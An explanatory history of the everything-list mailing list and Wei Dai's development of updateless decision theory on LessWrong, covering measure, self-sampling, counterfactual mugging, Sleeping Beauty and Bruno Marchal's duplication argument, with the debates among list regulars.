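# The everything-list from 2009 to 2015: Wei Dai's move to LessWrong and the debates that went on without him

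## The list and its questions before 2009

Wei Dai, a cryptographer and programmer, founded the everything-list in January 1998 as an email group for discussing the idea that all possible universes exist. This idea, called ensemble theory, has stronger and weaker versions, because "possible" can mean mathematical, computable or merely allowed by quantum mechanics. For a decade the members debated what a person living in such an ensemble should expect to see and, at Dai's prompting, what that person should do. Dai took the question about action to LessWrong, a website on human rationality that opened in 2009, and built a theory of choice there. Most other regulars stayed on the list and kept debating consciousness, personal identity and the foundations of physics.

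The puzzles came from an older mailing list for futurists, the Extropians. In September 1997, Dai asked the list what probabilities a person about to be copied should assign. The philosopher Nick Bostrom saw a likeness to the Doomsday argument, which holds that if you treat yourself as a random pick from all the humans who will ever live, your early place among them is evidence that humanity will end soon. Dai (1997), in *Re: copying related probability question*, agreed, and liked the copying version better. The Doomsday argument needs a "reference class", the set from which you count yourself as a random pick, and nobody knew how to choose it. In the copying puzzle, the reference class is the set of your potential clones.

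Four months later, in *ANNOUNCE*, Dai (1998) invited people to the new list and suggested five topics, all about what to believe. What is the set of all possible universes? What prior should I hold over which of them I am in? Why do we think the future is more random than the past, though neither is completely random? Before we have observed anything, should we expect there to be many observers, perhaps infinitely many? How can we predict the future and "postdict" the past?

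Dai attached three papers as a basis for discussion. Bostrom examined the Doomsday argument. Jürgen Schmidhuber, an AI researcher, proposed that a short program could compute every computable universe, including ours. Max Tegmark, a cosmologist, proposed that every mathematical structure exists physically and that we live in one of the structures that can contain observers.

### Measure and the two self-sampling rules

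If everything exists, then whatever can happen to you does happen somewhere, so knowing that an outcome is possible doesn't help you predict whether you will see it. Somewhere the laws of physics fail tomorrow and a talking white rabbit walks in. To explain why nobody should expect the rabbit, an ensemble theorist needs to weight the outcomes. A measure does this by assigning a number to each set of outcomes so that the number for two non-overlapping sets together is the sum of their separate numbers. The programmer Hal Finney reminded list members in *Re: probability and decision theory* (1998) that a measure whose total is 1 is a probability.

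The universal distribution was the list's best-developed candidate. Finney (2005), in *UD + ASSA*, gave a plain account of it. Take a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and consider all possible input programs. The measure of a pattern x is the fraction of them that output x. In symbols,

m(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over every program p that outputs x,

where |p| is the program's length in bits. Each bit saved doubles a program's contribution, so short programs dominate. A lawful universe has a short program, while a chaotic one needs a program that spells out its events one by one. Finney suspected that observers like us get most of their weight from programs in two parts, one that generates a universe and one that locates the observer inside it. Finney also held that exact copies count: the more copies of something exist, the more measure it has.

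Members of the list attached their weights to observer-moments, which Bostrom defined in Chapter 10 of *Anthropic Bias* as brief time-segments of an observer. They then split over two rules for turning these weights into expectations. Under absolute self-sampling, you treat your present observer-moment as a random draw from all observer-moments, weighted by measure. Under relative self-sampling, you treat your next observer-moment as a draw from only the successors of your present one.

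Suppose a machine scans a sleeping woman, destroys the original and builds ten copies, one in a red room and nine in a blue room. All ten wake with the same memories and their eyes shut. If each has equal measure, absolute self-sampling gives any of them a nine in ten chance of being in the blue room. The relative rule gives the woman the same chance when she asks, the night before, what she will see next. Now suppose the nine blue-room copies run in perfect step, sharing one experience, and eight of them die painlessly an hour later. Each blue-room moment after the deaths has a ninth of the weight of one before, so under the absolute rule she is much less likely to find herself in it. Under the relative rule, a blue-room copy considers only possible next moments. The dead have none, so she should be certain of surviving. The list's long quarrel over "quantum immortality" centred on this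 difference.

Jesse Mazer (2004), in *Re: Request for a glossary of acronyms*, hoped to keep both the absolute measure, which Mazer called a "probability-of-being", and the relative one, a "probability-of-becoming". Mazer suggested that each might determine the other, much as Google ranks a page by the rank of the pages that link to it. Russell Standish, a mathematician, answered that the two measures could coexist but the two rules could not. Standish (2005), in *Re: Many Pasts? Not according to QM...*, pointed out that under the relative rule only the moment of birth is drawn from the absolute measure. Youness Ayaita later doubted that there was a real dispute. Ayaita argued that "What will I experience next?" selects moments that include a memory of having just asked it, while an amnesiac's "Who am I?" selects quite different ones, so each question has its own measure and no fundamental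 one is needed. By then Dai was approaching a similar view by thinking about decisions.

### From probability to decisions, 1998 to 2006

Two months after founding the list, Dai asked whether probability means anything outside decision theory, and thought it did not. But if probability is part of decision theory, using probabilistic arguments to choose a decision theory is circular. Finney proposed looking at which kinds of reasoning evolution favours, and wondered whether the copying paradoxes fall outside the area where probability works.

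For a while Dai worked on the probabilities anyway. In *possibilities for I and Q* (1998), Dai suggested weighting observer-instants by the universal prior, which is close to the view Finney later defended. But by the following January Dai was limiting its use. *effective probability* (1999) quotes the example of finding that you are Hal Finney and not a bug-eyed alien. Dai argued that the premise that you are a random sample of all beings might explain this, but that since you know who you are, you can draw no new conclusions from it.

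In February 2001 Dai went further, in a thread headed *no need for anthropic reasoning* (2001). He described an oracle with no consciousness, built to accomplish some goal. Most proposals exclude such an oracle from the reference class, so it cannot reason about which observer it is, but it can still use a theory of everything. People can do the same by asking what would follow if all instances of them made a given choice. Finney resisted this view and treated measure as a fact that people have to face. In the thread *relevance of the real measure* (2001), Finney described someone who cares only about an unlikely outcome and bets accordingly. Finney allowed that such a person is rational "in a certain sense", but argued that they will very probably live through the other outcome and its consequences.

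In *decision theory papers*, Dai (2002) asked how many members shared an interest in decision theory as it bears on the all-universes hypothesis. Marcus Hutter, who had designed a theoretical agent that acts optimally in any computable environment, offered that work for discussion. In June Dai announced that the self-sampling assumption was incorrect. Dai (2002) soon retracted the claim, explaining that the bad result came from forgetting game theory, which is needed because copies of one person make separate choices that affect each other.

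The repair appeared that August as "a framework for multiverse decision theory". An agent considers every candidate description of the whole multiverse, every observer-moment it might be at within each, and every way its choice might change things. It multiplies the probabilities of these by the utility of the result and adds up the products. Because other observer-moments are running the same reasoning, a strategy is acceptable only if it is still the best choice when all of them follow it. Dai noticed that the probability of being at a particular observer-moment always appears multiplied by a utility, so you can raise one and lower the other without changing any decision. An agent's choices therefore can't show which part is belief and which is preference. A post of March 2006 continued this line of thought. According to the *Timeline of decision theory*, Dai later called it "a 2006 proto-UDT".

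### The die and the ninety copies

Dai broke with the universal distribution and absolute self-sampling (in Finney's shorthand, "UD+ASSA") in a pair of posts on 26 September 2007. In the first, *against UD+ASSA, part 1*, Dai (2007) attacked the sampling rule with a thought experiment. A mad scientist has uploaded your brain into a computer, from which you will never escape. The scientist rolls a fair ten-sided die, makes 90 more copies of you if it lands on 0, and then asks whether it did. All copies are identical and deterministic, so they must give the same answer, and a correct answer wins financial support for your family.

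There are ten equally weighted universes. The one with the 0 contains 91 copies of you and the other nine contain one each, so absolute self-sampling puts the chance that you are in the 0 universe at 0.91. Dai would still say "no", because that answer supports the family in nine times as many universes, and the number of copies makes no difference to the family. He suggested that people find self-sampling attractive because nobody has ever been able to copy minds, and without copying, the measure of your own observer-moment stays in proportion to the measure of what you can affect.

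Finney thought the story proved too little. If the copies lived apart for a few days, he argued, they would be 91 different people, and it would be compelling to think you were one of the larger group. You would still answer no for the family's sake, so a person can believe the probability and ignore it when betting. Dai replied that there is no reason to compute a number we end up ignoring. Stathis Papaioannou, another member, observed that the case depends on the family not being duplicated, and that a selfish prize would change the problem.

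Finney was right that the story does not refute the 0.91. If you keep that probability and the 91 copies share a single payout, "yes" is worth 0.91 × 1/91, or 0.01, and "no" is worth 0.09. This is the same nine to one ratio that Dai reached without self-sampling. The probability is therefore unnecessary here, but that doesn't make it false. Commenters on *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*, Dai's later repost of the messages on LessWrong, also questioned whether the universal distribution yields 0.91. Dai's figure depends on Finney's view that the number of copies matters, but picking out one copy among many takes extra bits, which might cancel the gain from having more of them.

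Dai (2007), in *against UD+ASSA, part 2*, turned to the distribution itself:

1. There are infinitely many universal Turing machines and each defines its own universal distribution. Nobody knows what would justify preferring one machine.
2. Computation is a small part of mathematics. If we cannot be sure that non-computable structures do not exist, our decisions have to allow for them, and the universal distribution gives them no weight.
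3. A substitute that weights sets by the length of their description in formal set theory covers more mathematics, but it again requires an arbitrary choice, this time of a set theory, and some conceivable things still fall outside it.
4. Without self-sampling there is nothing to sample, so nobody needs an objective measure. The weights can express how much a person cares about each outcome, and they can differ from person to person.

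Finney had partly anticipated the first step in 2005, when he noted that any two universal distributions agree to within a constant factor. This helps less than it seems to, because the constant can be enormous and we are usually comparing particular observers. The argument depends most on the fourth step, which Dai had been approaching since 1998. Dai also raised the practical worry that an AI built on the universal distribution would always believe that nothing non-computable exists, whatever it observed. Bruno Marchal found this mysterious, since even a simple formal system for arithmetic can prove that non-computable things exist.

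### Rolf Nelson's defence

A month later Rolf Nelson (2007), in *What are the consequences of UD+ASSA?*, took up the view Dai had dropped. Nelson did not want to live by it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, had pointed out that a believer might spend resources building a giant arrow pointing at themselves, so that a short program could find them more easily and their measure would rise. But as a possible science, the view seemed to Nelson the best available explanation of why we live among regular laws.

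Nelson's example has three universes. In the first, the laws of physics hold until 1 November 2007 and then change. In the second, they continue to hold. The third is a uniform gas in which a chance fluctuation looks like our world until that date. Everything we have observed fits all three, but everyone expects the second. The first universe needs a longer program than the second. The gas needs only a very short program, but its inhabitants are hard to find, so locating them takes a long address. Counting the length of the observer's address along with the length of the program therefore favors the second universe over both of the others.

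Dai wrote, "My current position is, forget the 'odds'." Dai would count as living in all three universes but would act as if only the second existed, caring little about the others because they are too arbitrary. Nelson asked whether caring was just probability under another name. Dai said it almost was, but gave a case where they differ. Someone most prefers an apple in universe A and an orange in universe B, then the reverse, then apples in both, and finally oranges in both. No set of weights can produce this ranking, because if replacing an apple with an orange is an improvement in A and also in B, two oranges should rank highest. But if both universes exist, preferring variety across them is not obviously irrational.

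Nelson found the examples convincing but did not see how they resolved the original problem. Dai split it into two questions. The first was why he should expect the future to be lawful, and he answered that he cared mainly about the universes where it is. The second was why he was in a lawful universe now, and he tentatively replied, borrowing a phrase from Brent Meeker, that "somebody has to live in law-like ones". Earlier in the thread Dai had admitted that this kind of answer did not seem satisfactory, and it still looks like the weak point of his position. When Nelson pressed him on the case of the gas, Dai answered that the region one could affect there had too little measure to care about. Dai was using Nelson's own weighting, but as a preference. The two would have acted alike, but Nelson hoped the weighting could be tested against physics, which is impossible if it is a preference.

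Nelson then tried building utility from the measure of experiences. Dai answered with a coin toss in which heads vaporises you and tails doubles your measure. A selfish agent of Nelson's kind would have to be indifferent to the offer. In Dai's alternative, an agent considers what would follow if everyone with exactly its experiences made the same choice, and ranks whole multiverses on that basis. Probability is then a special case, for agents whose preferences happen to form a weighted sum over regions of the multiverse. Dai thought that most of us are roughly like that, and that this is why probability has served us well.

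Nelson asked what the benefit of anything so general was. Dai replied that every narrower theory had led to counterintuitive conclusions, and that anyone trying to write an AI that makes sensible decisions might use the model as a starting point and as a sign of how far off that goal still was. The framework also turned the Doomsday argument into the question of whether we want people in our situation to act as if doom were near. Meeker objected that the answer might depend on whether doom was actually near, and the thread continued without a reply from Dai.

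### The regulars, and a new site

The people who would keep the list going after 2009 were already on it. Marchal, a logician in Brussels, argued that physics must follow from computation. Standish, at the University of New South Wales, had written a book on ensemble theory. Meeker often asked what a claim meant in terms of ordinary physics. John Clark, who also came from the Extropians, would spend years disputing Marchal's account of what a duplicated person can expect.

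Their conversation ranged widely. A physics teacher using the name Argand said hello in *joining* (2008), and within days the thread had turned to whether Nothing is unstable because it contains no answer to a question about its own duration. Günther Greindl, a philosopher in Vienna, objected that the word "nothing" refers to no object, like a null pointer in a program. In February 2009, Standish (2009) reviewed a paper by the former member Jacques Mallah that argued against quantum immortality, and found it disappointing.

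Dai had grown quieter on the list. The *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* lists twelve threads that Dai started there in 1998, two in 2007 and none in 2008 or 2009. Yudkowsky, who had discussed choice in an ensemble with Dai on the Extropians list in 2003, launched LessWrong in early 2009. Dai's first post on LessWrong, on 7 April, compared two standard decision theory problems, and by August Dai had published the proposal that became updateless decision theory.

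## Wei Dai's position: choose across all worlds instead of asking which one you are in

Dai published his theory on LessWrong on 13 August 2009, in a post called *Towards a New Decision Theory*. Yudkowsky had been hinting at an unpublished theory, Timeless Decision Theory. Dai doubted he would get to read it soon, so he combined some ideas from the site's discussions with a few of his own into what became updateless decision theory, or UDT.

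### An algorithm that chooses its own output

Dai asks you to imagine that you are an AI's decision algorithm. You have your own source code, S, and a string of bits, X, which holds all your memories and sensory data. You must return another string, Y, as your decision. Saying "run S" doesn't explain how to choose Y, because Dai wants to know what S should be.

He starts with the narrower question of what difference it makes if S, given X, returns Y instead of some other string Z. Any program that runs S on X as a subroutine will get Y, and if you know how the program works, you can trace what happens next. The choice also affects programs that don't contain S, such as those with a different subroutine that always gives the same output as S, or always gives the first bit of that output. These subroutines are logically tied to S, so in choosing Y you also determine what they return.

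Dai then treats the physical universe as one more program that runs S or, if the universe is not computable, as a mathematical object with S embedded in it. We may not know which program our universe is, so the algorithm has to handle many candidates:

1. A designer gives S a list of world programs, P1, P2 and so on, and a utility function U. A joint history, E, is a full record of how all these programs run, and U gives each E a score.
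2. S receives an input X.
3. For each output Y that it could return, S estimates how probable every E would be if it returned Y.
4. S returns the Y with the highest expected utility.

Tyrrell McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory* (2011), wrote the quantity that S maximises as

EU_X(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) U(E), summed over every E,

where M(X, Y, E) is the probability of E if S answers X with Y. These probabilities come from what Dai called a "mathematical intuition", and he left open how it would work.

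S never works out which world it is in. Some world programs may never run S on X or depend on its output in any other way. They run the same way whatever S returns, so S can leave them out of the comparison. A Bayesian would set their probabilities to zero and scale up the rest, but S doesn't need to, which is why people call the theory updateless.

S can still behave like a Bayesian when that is best. In one of Dai's examples, an urn holds five red and five white balls, and the agent must state the chance of red before each draw and receives a logarithmic score. The world program takes a number that fixes the order of the draws. The answers that score best on average over all possible orders are the ones a Bayesian would give: 1/2 for the first ball, then 4/9 for the second if the first was red. The agent finds them by looking for the best response to each sequence of draws, without ever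 revising a belief about which order it is in.

Because U scores all the worlds together, an agent's preferences about one world can depend on what happens in another. Dai had argued for allowing this in 2007, using the example of the apple and the orange. Ordinary probabilities are again the special case in which preferences about each world are independent.

Two months before the UDT post, Dai had raised the same issue on LessWrong in *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* (2009). Indexical uncertainty is uncertainty about which person or copy you are, rather than about what the world is like. The axiom holds that if you prefer A to B, you should also prefer a gamble between A and C to a gamble between B and C at the same odds. This is sensible in an ordinary lottery, since you get only one prize and the others can't affect how much you enjoy it. But when the gamble is over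 which copy you are, every prize goes to one of the copies, and you may well care about the combination.

### Counterfactual mugging

Updating and not updating lead to different choices in a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. Omega, a being that predicts people's choices, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands tails, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would have paid on heads. The coin has landed heads, and Omega is asking for the $100.

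Dai wrote this as a short world program in which the agent starts with $100. If Omega's predictions are reliable, the final balances are:

| Response to heads | Balance after heads | Balance after tails | Expected balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

An agent that has updated on seeing heads considers only the first column of balances and refuses to pay, while Dai's agent considers both columns and pays. Omega does not have to be a very good predictor for paying to be worthwhile. Paying costs $100 in half of the cases, or $50 on average, and each percentage point it adds to the chance of a favourable prediction is worth $50 on average. So an agent that cares about the expected balance should pay if doing so raises that chance by more than one point.

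The obvious objection is that on heads you hand over $100 and get nothing for it. The best reply is that anyone writing the agent's code before the toss would want it to pay. A different puzzle led Dai to consider this argument in the comments. Two people each design an AI, and the AIs will meet once in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Neither AI can see the other's code. Dai didn't think it irrational for human players to defect in such a game. But he thought that people who would defect themselves should also program their AIs to defect, even if that means writing an exception into an updateless algorithm.

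Dai disliked exceptions, so he tried a rule without any. Suppose the AI's creator had enough time and computing power to make a table listing the best output for every possible input. The AI should return the output that table would list for the input it receives. An AI following this rule pays Omega and also handles the designers' game, though Dai was unsure how the rule related to the algorithm in his post. One reader called it "pass the buck" decision theory. Another pointed out that the creator's preferences are too large and too hidden for anyone to write down, so the table replaces the original difficulty with one that programmers can't address.

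### All of mathematics as the default setting

Dai's last example is Tegmark's Level IV multiverse, which contains all mathematical structures. It was one of the ideas that the everything-list had started from, and Dai now proposed it as the default setting for any general decision theory. He argued that we can't rule out that all mathematical structures exist physically, and that even if they don't, we might have preferences about the structures themselves, in which case their physical existence wouldn't matter.

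An agent in this setting needs preferences over all of mathematics, which Dai suggested representing as a ranking of statements in a formal set theory. It then "optimizes" the parts of mathematics that depend logically on its decisions and that it can reason about. The agent can choose only its own output, so it can't make a theorem false, but some mathematical facts, such as how a certain program runs, follow from that output.

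The choice of default also answered a worry that Dai had brought over from the list. In *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*, posted in May 2009 to a Google group called One Logic, Dai (2009) asked how people or an AI should deal with uncertainty if they can't use a universal distribution as their prior, and linked to one of his everything-list threads. Yudkowsky replied that the universal distribution does not assume a computable universe. It is only meant to do as well as any computable way of assigning probabilities, and any reasoning we manage to do about non-computable things is itself computable. This is a good defence of the distribution as a tool for prediction, but Dai also wanted an agent to be able to care about what happens in a non-computable world. UDT allows this directly, because a UDT agent can have preferences about any structure it can describe.

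The Level IV agent still needs an arbitrary choice of set theory, which Dai had complained about in 2007, but that choice is now part of its preferences. Dai also named two open problems that this setting raises in their most general form: how an agent should handle uncertainty about mathematics, and how to translate vague human preferences into exact ones over mathematical objects. He noted that using expected utility for mathematical uncertainty was itself a placeholder.

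### Two copies that must choose differently

In February 2010 Dai found a fault in the algorithm itself. Omega tells you that it has just copied you and numbered the copies 1 and 2. You are number 1. Each copy chooses A or B without talking to the other. If the choices differ, each copy gets $10, and otherwise neither gets anything.

Given the input "1", the original algorithm works out what would follow from returning A. If it finds that copy 2 would also return A, then by symmetry returning B would mean that copy 2 returns B, so both options look worthless. If it finds that copy 2 would return B, then by symmetry both options look equally good, and it might as well return A. But copy 2 goes through the same reasoning and also returns A, so they get nothing.

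Dai's repair, UDT1.1, puts the input aside at first. The algorithm considers every complete mapping from inputs to outputs, and here there are four: both copies choose A, both choose B, 1 chooses A and 2 chooses B, or the reverse. The last two are equally good. Since the copies run the same code they break the tie in the same way, and each then looks up its own number in the mapping they have both picked. In McAllister's notation, the agent finds the mapping f that maximises

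EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) U(E), summed over every E,

and then answers X with f(X). X appears nowhere in the sum, so the agent can do the calculation once, before it has seen anything, and remember the result. This comes close to the giant table that Dai had imagined six months earlier.

Dai had long been interested in copies whose choices affect each other. In June 2002 he gave the everything-list a puzzle in which one copy's choice decides which television their original wins, while the other's decides between a stereo and a television.

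Some readers saw no difficulty in the 2010 example, since most people would match 1 with A and 2 with B. Dai answered that the task was to design an algorithm that solves this problem along with every other one it might face. Another reader pointed out that the original formula gives the right answer if the mathematical intuition happens to match 1 with A and 2 with B. That is true, but coordination then depends on the intuition, and nobody had specified how it works. UDT1.1 doesn't rely on that match as long as the agents share code and preferences. If their code differs, they may break ties differently. A reader asked what two such agents should do if Omega labels them with a spade and a club, symbols that have no agreed order. Dai took the example as a sign that logical connections may not be enough to produce a good and fair outcome among agents who want different things.

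### The problems that led to the theory

In *List of Problems That Motivated UDT* (June 2012), Dai listed ten problems that had motivated the first version. Five are recognisably from the everything-list: the Sleeping Beauty puzzle, indexical uncertainty in general, how to make decisions if all possible worlds exist, quantum immortality, and how to avoid assuming that we live in a computable universe.

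The Sleeping Beauty problem shows most clearly how UDT handles such problems. Experimenters put a woman to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and make her forget the first waking before the second. People disagree about whether, on waking, she should think the probability of tails is 1/2 or 2/3. Suppose that at each waking she can pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the coin landed tails. If she always buys, she loses 60 cents on heads and gains 80 cents on tails, an average gain of 10 cents. If the experimenters count only one purchase per toss, she gains only 40 cents on tails and loses 10 cents on average. So she should buy in the first case and refuse in the second. She can work this out from the fair coin and the payment rule, without deciding how likely it is that this waking follows tails.

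Two of the other problems are how to design an AI that cares about the outside world, not just its own sensory inputs, and how an AI should reason about mathematical statements it can't yet prove. Dai also listed the Prisoner's Dilemma, Newcomb's problem and the general question of what decisions are. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor has already put $1 million in a closed box if it expects you to take only that box and leave an open one containing $1,000. UDT leaves the $1,000 because the prediction is logically tied to the choice. Dai later recalled that until he saw Yudkowsky's hints, he had accepted the usual academic view that a rational person takes both boxes and defects in a single Prisoner's Dilemma. So he got this part of the theory from LessWrong, but the attempt to do without anthropic probabilities was already his own.

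One commenter argued that quantum immortality did not belong on the list, because the hard part is turning our ordinary wishes into preferences about branches of the wavefunction, and after that older decision theories give the same answer as UDT. Dai replied that before UDT he had not understood how a wavefunction could depend on anyone's decision. He had considered a theory in which the wavefunction is fixed and a decision selects the branch in which your consciousness continues, which more or less assumes quantum immortality. The commenter may be right that the finished theory adds nothing here, but Dai was describing how he arrived at it.

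Another commenter thought the whole subject rested on a confusion. He argued that nobody sees a philosophical problem when an engineer wires two robot arms in parallel to one controller, and that two identical controllers with an arm each need no different treatment. Dai answered that his interest was mostly philosophical. The first link in his list led to a 1997 post about copying and probability, from a time when he had no interest in AI. He asked whether the critic would also dismiss Aristotle's work on logic. The critic replied that philosophy helps when it builds high-level concepts out of lower-level ones, but that philosophers tend to work in the other direction. The two largely agreed about the robot arms, since UDT also treats one choice as controlling every instance of the algorithm, but they disagreed about whether anyone needs a theory to say so.

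### Where do the preferences come from?

By 2023 Dai was no longer sure that UDT was on the right track. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* he wrote that it had once looked like a clear advance because it dealt neatly with several problems. He said anthropic reasoning had first led him in this direction. But the theory had replaced one big open problem with many, most of which remained open.

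The most serious doubt goes back to Dai's exchanges on the everything-list. UDT treats rival views about anthropic reasoning as different preferences. Dai now asked whether this was right and, if so, "where are these preferences supposed to come from?" In the Sleeping Beauty example, the experimenters' payment rule determines how much each waking counts, but no such rule determines how much we should care about a lawful universe compared with a chaotic one, or about a world with a million copies of us compared with a world with one. If Dai's own preference for lawful universes has no source, UDT has only renamed the old problem of measure. The question remains open. *Probabilities are not the right concept*, a later post that builds on Dai among others, examines several definitions of probability, finds that none of them works, and leaves the question of what should replace them to future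 posts.

A related doubt concerns selfishness. U scores joint histories, and nothing in a history marks which person is you. A UDT agent can therefore care about someone who fits a certain description, but not about itself as such. Humans apparently do care about themselves as such, and Dai argues that these values are unstable. Before being copied, you would arrange for copy 1 to give up $10 so that copy 2 gets $100, but a selfish copy 1 would later refuse. UDT avoids the conflict only by assuming that the agent has no selfish values, which doesn't help people who do. A commenter who was developing a mathematical theory of agents called infra-Bayesianism replied that it is always sensible to commit in advance to caring about your copies, and that people who don't are being irrational, much like those who overvalue immediate rewards.

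Other doubts about UDT concern how it fares against other agents. Suppose that most of a population follows UDT and a few members follow causal decision theory, which counts only what an action causes. They are paired at random to play the Prisoner's Dilemma once, and nobody knows which kind of agent they face. The UDT agents cooperate, since they are probably facing their own kind. The causal agents defect and do better, so they have a good reason not to convert. UDT can also put a more intelligent agent at a disadvantage. Suppose two players each write down a sum of money and get what they wrote only if the total is no more than $10. A person who writes $9 against a superintelligence can expect it to foresee this and settle for $1. UDT has no good defence here, because it still updates on what it calculates, even though it doesn't update on what it observes. Dai wrote that the obvious remedy,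 an agent that is updateless about logic too, has its own difficulties.

People also lack access to their own source code, so it is unclear how they could use the theory. The mathematical intuition was also still missing. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz had raised this problem in 2018 against functional decision theory, a variant of UDT that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed at the former Singularity Institute. To apply that theory, you need the probability of each outcome on the supposition that the theory recommends a certain act. If the theory actually recommends a different act, you are supposing something impossible, and someone has to specify how to do that.

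The infra-Bayesian commenter was more hopeful, and argued that recent progress supported the intuition behind UDT even if every early formal version was wrong. The infra-Bayesian approach gives definite answers to anthropic questions, but the commenter admitted that they are bizarre. One way to accept them, the commenter said, would be to hold that only the best-off of several copies of you matters. Dai was not persuaded, and said that in his experience philosophical ideas that look close to a solution usually run into new problems. He also said he would find it unsatisfying if the choice of prior in the commenter's theory turned out to be subjective, although in 2007 he had been content to let the weights on worlds differ from person to person.

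He has still kept the basic outlook. In 2010 he suggested that you consider yourself to be all your copies at once, including any in simulations, though you might care mainly about the one outside. Fifteen years later he gave the copies inside and outside simulations about equal importance, partly because he had been lucky in ways that seemed more likely inside a simulation. UDT can accommodate this reasoning, although it looks like ordinary updating. Memories of good luck are part of the input X, and if most of the copies who have those memories are in simulations, most of the effects of their choice will be there too.

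In *Problems I've tried to legibilize* (November 2025), Dai listed the problems, mostly about AI risk, that he had tried to make clear to other people. They include problems with UDASSA, the current name for the "UD+ASSA" view he gave up in 2007, and with UDT. In March 2026 he added that, as far as he knew, nothing had yet replaced the placeholder from 2009, expected utility for mathematical uncertainty. By then he had mostly stopped working on decision theory and turned to metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how it makes progress. Metaphilosophy was a main subject of his interview that June for Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, which asks whether we have to solve metaphilosophy before we can trust AIs with questions about the long-run future.

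## The regulars' positions: does physics follow from computation, and what can a duplicated person expect?

With updateless decision theory, people who are about to be copied can decide how to act without first asking which copy they will turn out to be. Marchal thought the laws of physics depend on the answer to that question, so nobody could set it aside. In *UDA (Universal Dovetailer Argument)*, Marchal (2000) presented to the list an argument he had been developing since the 1980s. He later sent newcomers to the version in *The Origin of Physical Laws and Sensations* (Marchal, 2004).

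Marchal starts from computationalism, which he splits into three assumptions, and asks what follows from them without defending them. The first is that there is some level of detail, perhaps neurons or perhaps atoms, at which a doctor could replace you with a digital device and you would notice nothing. The second is that all universal computers can simulate one another exactly. The third is that arithmetical statements are true or false whether or not anyone, or any physical universe, exists.

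### Eight steps from a digital brain to arithmetic

The traveller leaves from Brussels in the paper and from Helsinki in most of the list posts.

1. A machine scans you in Helsinki, destroys your body and sends the description to another city, where a second machine rebuilds you. If you would survive with a digital brain, you survive this too.
2. The second machine waits a year before rebuilding you. An outside observer's diary mentions the delay, but the diary you carry with you can't. Marchal uses these two diaries to define the third-person and first-person points of view.
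3. Machines rebuild you in both Washington and Moscow. You will survive, but you can't predict which city you will see. Marchal calls this first-person indeterminacy and gives each city a probability of 1/2.
4. One of the two machines waits a year. Neither copy can feel the delay, so the odds stay the same.
5. The scanner leaves the original alive. This amounts to rebuilding you in Helsinki with no delay and somewhere else later, so the odds are still 1/2.
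6. A computer rebuilds you inside a simulation of the city. For a while at least, you can't tell, so the odds stay the same.
7. Somewhere in the universe, a computer runs the universal dovetailer forever. It produces your present state infinitely often, followed by every continuation that a computer can simulate.
8. The universe turns out to be too small for such a computer. Marchal argues that this makes no difference.

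Step 5 is hard to accept because it says that someone who has only been scanned should expect an even chance of waking up elsewhere. Marchal answers that if you were certain of staying put, your copy in the other city would know you were wrong, though it could never convince the original.

The dovetailer of step 7 runs each program a little at a time because some programs never stop, and no general method can exclude them. Suppose a computer could list all the programs that always stop with an answer: P1, P2, P3 and so on. We could write a program that takes a number n, runs Pn on n, and adds 1 to the result. This program would always stop, so it would be on the list, say as Pk. But given k, it would have to return both Pk(k) and Pk(k) + 1, which is impossible, so no computer can produce such a list.

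Suppose you are about to drop a pen. Your state at that moment occurs infinitely often in the dovetailer's run, in computations that continue in different ways. All of these continuations count, since steps 4 to 6 showed that the odds don't change if a continuation comes late, is virtual, or exists alongside your original body. So you can rely on the pen to fall only if it falls in nearly all of them, by some suitable measure, and physics becomes the study of that measure. This is relative self-sampling, with computations supplying the successors of your present moment.

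Someone who believes in matter can still reply that the universe is too small to run much of the dovetailer. Marchal thought this reply ad hoc but granted that it was logically possible, which is why he needed step 8. If step 8 works, no physical computer is needed, because arithmetic already contains every computation. In August 2014 he wrote that he did not have to assume the dovetailer, because its existence follows from the school rules for addition and multiplication, or from two equations of combinatory logic, Kxy = x and Sxyz = xz(yz).

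### What "I" refers to after copying

Clark never got past step 3. In July 2015 Marchal tried a new version of the thought experiment, in which both copies get a cup of coffee on arrival, and asked what the traveller in Helsinki should expect. Clark said he would expect coffee "regardless of the precise meaning of the personal pronoun", since both copies would get it, and added that this made the thought experiment dull.

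Marchal thought this answer settled the matter. He applied a rule from modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity. Under this rule, you can be certain of something if it is true in every continuation open to you and at least one continuation exists. The traveller can therefore be certain of coffee and of seeing either Washington or Moscow, but not of seeing both, since neither copy does. The traveller can be sure of finding a single city on the other side of the door, but cannot say which one.

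This shows that we can make some predictions across a duplication without first settling what "I" refers to, since Clark had just made one. It doesn't show that the traveller is ignorant of anything. "I will see Washington" fails the test because one copy will find it false, and the traveller already knows that. Clark pressed this point in April 2019, when the two were still arguing. Everyone in Helsinki could predict that the man in Washington would see Washington and the man in Moscow would see Moscow, so he asked what they had failed to predict. We can say which answer was right after a coin toss, but not after a duplication, even with both diaries in front of us.

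Clark also took "the Helsinki man" to mean anyone who remembers being him, and concluded that the Helsinki man will see two cities. Marchal replied that neither diary will record seeing both. He offered five predictions to write down before departure: that I will die, that I will see Washington, that I will see Moscow, that I will see both at once, and that I will see one or the other. Only the last would later be marked correct by both copies. Clark answered that there is no such thing as "the" first-person experience once there are two of them. Clark was describing what the copies see in total and Marchal what each one sees, and both descriptions are accurate.

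The uncertainty is hard to deny after the copying and before the doors open, when each copy sits in a closed box. A copy may know every detail of the experiment and still not know which city is outside. "I" now refers to just one person, so Clark's objection does not apply. Marchal might have done better to start from the box, because a person whose present state occurs in many computations is always in much the same position. The remaining dispute is whether the traveller in Helsinki already has this uncertainty before the copying.

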